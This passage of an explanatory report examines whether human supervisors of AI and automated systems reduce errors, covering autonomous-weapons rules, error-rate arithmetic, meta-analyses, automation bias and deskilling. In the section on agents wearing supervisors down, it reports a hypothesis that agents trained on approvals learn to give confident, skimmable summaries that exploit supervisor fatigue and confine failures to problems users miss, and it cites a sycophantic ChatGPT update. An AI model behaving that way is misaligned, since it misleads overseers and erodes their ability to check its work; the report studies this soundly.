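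In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put similar words into law. The department can rewrite a directive itself, but only Congress could change the law. The bill would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the draft keeps the word "appropriate", so it would not settle how much judgment is enough.

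### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Campaigners including Amnesty International wanted the conference to start a year of negotiations on a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) attributes years of stalemate largely to states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

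The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives countries two years to develop an international instrument. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop".

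The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. In a statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The committee wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In October, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Broad support isn't enough under a consensus rule, so the next two years could end without a binding agreement.

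Campaigners also want to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Checking whether an army met that standard would be difficult. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack, so outsiders can't count how many wrong targets operators have refused or let through.

### How time and a checkable answer change the job

The table compares the usual arrangements in the four fields.

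| | Breast screening | Driverless cars | Hiring | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine produces | A risk score and marks on the images | Driving, and requests for help | A score or recommendation | A suggested target, or an attack |
| Must a person approve? | Yes, for every woman | Usually only when the car can't proceed alone | Usually | Depends on the weapon |
| How long the person has | About a minute per examination | A second or two for a safety driver, longer for an assistant if the car can wait | Hours or days, if the employer allows it | From half a second to hours |
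| What the person can see | The images, the score and the marks | The road for a safety driver, a slightly delayed view for an assistant | Single applications, but seldom the overall pattern | Sometimes not even the target |
| What researchers have measured | Cancers found and missed, false alarms and workload | Staffing and delays, but not public request rates | Whether people correct biased advice | Very little in public |

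An approval gate is practical only if the machine can wait. A machine that reads mammograms or screens job applications can wait days for a person's approval. A car can wait if it has stopped somewhere safe, but not while another car is swerving towards it. When a machine can't wait, people have to do most of their work before it starts, for instance by testing it and limiting where it may operate.

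The time a person needs depends on the job. A radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour has 72 seconds for each, the same as the benefits clerk with 400 claims a day. But the radiologist has trained for years to read this kind of image, and most of the relevant evidence is on the screen. The clerk may have to read a file and telephone the claimant.

If people can check the right answer later, they can test the supervisor as well as the machine. Biopsies and two years of cancer records showed how Swedish radiologists and their software performed together, and a health service could use such records to decide where a second reader is worth the cost. Driving companies could likewise check a sample of their assistants' answers against recordings of the road, because a reviewer can usually tell whether a bus had its stop sign out.

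Employers, like banks, rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done, so they have no equivalent of a biopsy to check decisions against. But they can still test for discrimination by showing recruiters the same application under a man's name and a woman's name, with the same recommendation attached, and counting how often the decisions differ. If they differ, the employer knows that something is wrong, even without knowing which decision was right.

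Investigators can sometimes establish after an attack whether a weapon hit its intended target. But officers who saw the same evidence might disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians was acceptable, because that is a judgment. If an operator has only half a second, nobody can make that judgment during the attack. The commander who activates the weapon has to make it beforehand, by choosing a place and a period in which few civilians are likely to be nearby, and by not using the weapon if the commander can't know that.

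## Does a human supervisor prevent errors?

Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong. Its supervisor corrects 60% of those errors but also changes 3% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. The review lowers the error rate only slightly, to 4.85%. If engineers then improve the model until it gets only 1% of cases wrong, and the supervisor corrects and introduces errors at the same rates, the review raises the error rate to about 3.4%.

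| In 1,000 cases | Model wrong on 5% | Model wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the supervisor catches | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the supervisor misses | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs the supervisor spoils | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Errors after the review | 48.5 | 33.7 |

The result depends on the supervisor's *detection rate*, the share of the model's errors they correct, and their *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs they wrongly change. If the model's error rate is e, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

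final error rate = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f.

The review reduces errors only if e is greater than f/(d + f), which here is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. As the model improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly override. The share of overrides that are right falls from about half with the weaker model to about one in six with the better one.

A supervisor who overrides less often may do better. If one catches only 40% of errors but spoils 0.5% of correct outputs, the weaker model's error rate falls to 3.5% and the better model's rises slightly, to 1.1%. An employer who counted only the errors caught would overlook the spoiled outputs and prefer the worse supervisor.

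Counting all errors equally can also mislead. Suppose the better model's errors are all missed cracks in a water company's oldest pipes, and each missed crack costs $2,000. The first supervisor's errors are all needless repair visits, which cost $100 each. Catching six cracks saves $12,000, while the needless visits cost about $3,000 and the reviews cost $5,000. The supervisor therefore saves the company about $4,000 overall, despite more than tripling the number of errors.

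### Better than a person, worse than the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision. The researchers compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone, since an organisation could use that one by itself.

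In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures. Both analyses use *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

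| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 comparisons from 106 experiments | 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimate of that shortfall, −0.35, is based on only 171 comparisons because most of the newer experiments never tested AI alone. The researchers also checked their agents' work on samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so some extracted figures may be wrong. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, and their results are in the same direction.

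In the 2024 analysis, the losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (−0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to share, because a person can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In a decision task, the person and the AI usually both make the whole decision, and the person, like most supervisors, then has to judge which is right.

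It also mattered who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One team, Cabrera and colleagues, found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

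On balance, people added four errors to the AI's answers for every 100 hotel reviews, but removed 17 for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This complicates human oversight, because organisations often adopt a model for tasks it does better than their staff.

These averages can't predict what will happen in a particular workplace, because results varied widely between experiments. They also measure performance over all cases, so a supervisor who slightly lowers accuracy might still prevent a few disasters.

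The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no *outcome feedback*, which means telling participants the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. Compared with the better of the human and the AI working alone, the pair scored +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

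The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The estimate was +0.30 with both explanations and feedback, though the true effect could plausibly be zero or below. It was −0.31, and clearly negative, with explanations alone. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about the studies that included it could explain the difference. But if feedback does help, supervisors in hiring and lending are at a disadvantage, because they seldom learn whether they were right to reject someone.

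### Accepting a wrong answer

Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias can cause two kinds of error. A supervisor makes an *omission error* by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and a *commission error* by following wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Green cites, people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid made both kinds of error and did worse at monitoring than people without an aid.

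The same thing happens outside the laboratory. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. For example, if 20 of every 100 matches were right, officers would accept 60, and at least 40 of those would be wrong. The recruiters in the previous section's hiring experiment made a less visible version of this mistake when they followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

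A supervisor can also distrust correct answers, which raises the false-alarm rate. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. It is hard to prove that any single detention was a mistake, but this difference in treatment suggests that the overrides added bias.

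### Rare errors and fading attention

If a benefits clerk checks 400 drafts a day and the software gets one in 1,000 wrong, the clerk will be shown an error about every two and a half days. Few people can stay alert for that long with nothing to find. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

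*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites the argument that it is rational to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably, so paying less attention isn't always a personal failing. If nothing bad happens for a while, inattention can become what psychologists call *learned carelessness*. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers also refused the dangerous command less often late in a session, though the comparison was between different people.

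The arithmetic at the start of this section may therefore overstate how well supervisors of very good models perform, because it keeps the detection rate at 60% however rare errors become. If the detection rate fell to 30% as the model improved, the final error rate would be 3.7% instead of 3.4%. But a less attentive supervisor might also override the model less often and so spoil fewer correct outputs.

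### Losing track of what is happening

An attentive supervisor can still fail if they don't know what the system has been doing. Endsley and Kiris tested this "out of the loop" problem in a 1995 experiment, in which they gave people an automated adviser for a navigation task and then made it fail. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was that people had switched from working on the problem to passively receiving information about it.

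AI agents make this worse because there is so much to follow. Mitchell and colleagues list an agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools, the settings it gives those tools and its exchanges with other agents. An agent might change 40 files in an hour and then ask its user to approve one more edit. To judge that edit, the user may need to know why the agent made the earlier ones, and a user who was answering email at the time has to reconstruct the reasons. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, programmers felt distant from code they were supposed to review and found it hard to fix even simple problems.

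### Do supervisors lose their skills?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they consider people slow or unreliable, but still rely on a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something unusual has gone wrong. But someone who only watches gets little practice, and gets even less as the machine becomes more reliable.

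Her argument is plausible, but there is limited evidence that AI causes this loss of skill, called *deskilling*. The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the video, but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the unassisted procedures from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), which reviews the study for other specialists, gives the main figures.

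The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures. After it arrived, the rate in 648 unassisted procedures was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Patients differed between the two periods, and it isn't clear how the centres chose which patients had an unassisted procedure after the software arrived. The later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference doesn't explain the drop. But the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, so any lost skill may have mainly affected detection of less dangerous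 growths.

A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
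|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The data are still consistent with a modest loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% for the experienced doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

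*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, treats that study's results as reassuring. Deskilling in medicine is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established fact. All of this evidence concerns how well doctors work without AI. A supervisor has to notice growths that the software misses, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how often doctors did so.

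### When oversight makes a bad system look safe

Green argues that an ineffective supervisor can do harm even without adding errors, because their presence persuades people to accept a system they would otherwise reject.

Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person be free to depart from the machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies rely on. Green argues that, as a result, officials and the public feel safe using a flawed algorithm because they expect a person to check it, and that when it causes harm, blame falls on the front-line employee rather than on the managers who chose it.

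Rules about overrides can lead human supervisors to add errors. Some guidance says regulators should treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if staff agree with it too often. But if the software is wrong in 1% of cases and staff override 5% to prove their independence, at least four in five of their overrides will be mistakes. Green recommends fixing or abandoning software that needs that many overrides.

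Green proposes replacing human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that it suits the decision and that the planned supervision works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic body had approved it.

Some of the evidence is more favourable to supervisors than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions that staff who screened reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators noticed a machine's mistakes. An approval process can also become a formality if officials sign reports they haven't read. But Green's central demand, that agencies show supervision works before they rely on it, doesn't depend on supervisors always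 failing. An agency that can't estimate its staff's detection and false-alarm rates hasn't shown that supervision works.

### Do agents wear their supervisors down?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Green and argue that people get worse at supervising agents the longer they do it, because they stop practising the task, lose track of the details and approve requests out of habit.

They also describe how users' fatigue could affect the agents. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of good work and train the next version on it. A tired user approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a long one that admits problems. Training would then favour confident summaries, which make it even easier to approve work without reading. The agent would in effect be exploiting its supervisor's fatigue to earn rewards, even though nobody intended this. An agent that could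 predict which problems a user was likely to miss might also limit its failures to those.

The second half of this argument follows from how training on human feedback works, and OpenAI's sycophantic ChatGPT update shows that approval can be a bad guide. But the full loop is a hypothesis, because nobody has followed a group of supervisors and the agents trained on their approvals to see whether both got worse. Much of the evidence that agents harm their users' judgment comes from other kinds of AI, older automation or people's own reports. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear decline after using AI, and experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agent more often than new users do.

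Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. Both points are fair reasons to measure supervisors' performance over time, but neither is evidence of how quickly it declines.

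### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and give four conditions a person must meet to do that. The European Data Protection Supervisor's list comes from these conditions. The person needs a real way to intervene (*causal power*), enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it (*epistemic access*), the ability to decide on an action and carry it out (*self-control*), and fitting intentions. Exhaustion can take away self-control, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

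A supervisor has to meet all four conditions. A clerk with a working override button, good training and a quiet office will still miss errors if their bonus depends on how many drafts they approve. Automation bias and loss of situation awareness mainly weaken epistemic access, while boredom weakens self-control. Some measures help with one condition but hurt another. Requiring supervisors to explain their decisions may encourage them to read carefully, but if they have to write a report only when they override the system, they may accept an output they know is wrong.

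According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people sense this. Participants oversaw a system whose drone crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, not how many crashes they could prevent, but it is a reason not to call someone a supervisor without giving them real options.

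The four conditions describe a capable supervisor but don't show whether supervision works in practice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three goals, each harder than the one before:

1. *Handover.* A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
2. *Error detection.* A person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them.
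3. *Synergy.* A person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, so that the two together can do better than either alone.

These goals need different tests. An automated-driving company can test handover by timing how quickly drivers regain control. Testing error detection requires cases with known answers. Testing synergy requires a comparison with the machine alone, which most of the experiments in the 2026 update lacked. A company should have to show synergy if it claims that its supervisors improve decisions, but not if it promises only a safe handover.

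Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into several layers. In a hospital that uses AI to read head scans, a radiologist might correct a single report in real time, an engineer might look for drift across thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might order retraining. If real-time review raises the error rate, as it did with the better model at the start of this section, the hospital could reduce that review and keep the other layers. It would still need someone to take over when the software fails.

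### Which remedies have measured effects?

A supervisor can record an answer before seeing the machine's. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer somewhat, though people like the system less. Recording answers first also lets an employer see how often supervisors would have been right alone. However, supervisors have to work through every case, which takes back much of the time saved by automation. If they stick to their first answers, the method could also backfire in a task like spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 55% of the time.

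An employer can measure a supervisor's detection rate directly by adding known mistakes to the queue, counting how many the supervisor catches and removing them all before they take effect. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. A supervisor who catches 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 50% to 70%. Planting also makes errors more common, so supervisors may catch a larger share during the test than they normally would. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving supervisors a break or retraining when they miss a planted error, but give no figures for how many real errors this would prevent.

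Training people with examples of a system's failures can help them recognise similar ones later, according to research that Sterz and colleagues cite. Green cites a review in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine. These findings are compatible because someone may learn to recognise a particular fault but not check for it every time.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts and regular work without AI. These measures are cheap to try, and coal crews who alternate between the control room and the tunnels already do something similar. But the evidence for them comes mostly from psychologists' research on fatigue. An employer could test them by comparing how many planted errors people catch at the start and end of shifts of different lengths.

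*Better interfaces.* The clearest measured gain comes from the experiment with permission prompts for AI agents. Volunteers approved unsafe requests less than half as often when the prompt was organised around the action's combined effect as when it gave a short description. Explanations have a weaker record. Green cites experiments in which they made people trust wrong advice more, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no clear benefit. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar link for gains over the better of the person or the AI alone.

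An interface can also make supervision more bearable without being shown to prevent errors. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the kinds of answer the AI handled badly. The researchers based 12 design recommendations on such comments, but did not test whether an interface that followed them would help people find more wrong marks.

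A supervisor who repeats the whole task has to choose each time between their own answer and the AI's. In the 2026 update, human-AI pairs did better relative to the stronger partner working alone when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This result comes from comparing different studies, so it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

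Sterz and colleagues describe a more specific version with experimental support. The model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set for a photograph of a pipe contains only "crack", the software acts on it. If the set is "crack or corrosion", an inspector chooses between the two. In some tasks, people who had to choose from such a set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. But the inspector can't pick the right answer if it isn't in the set, and nobody looks at the photograph if the set contains a single wrong answer. The company would still need to audit a random sample of the cases its inspectors never see.
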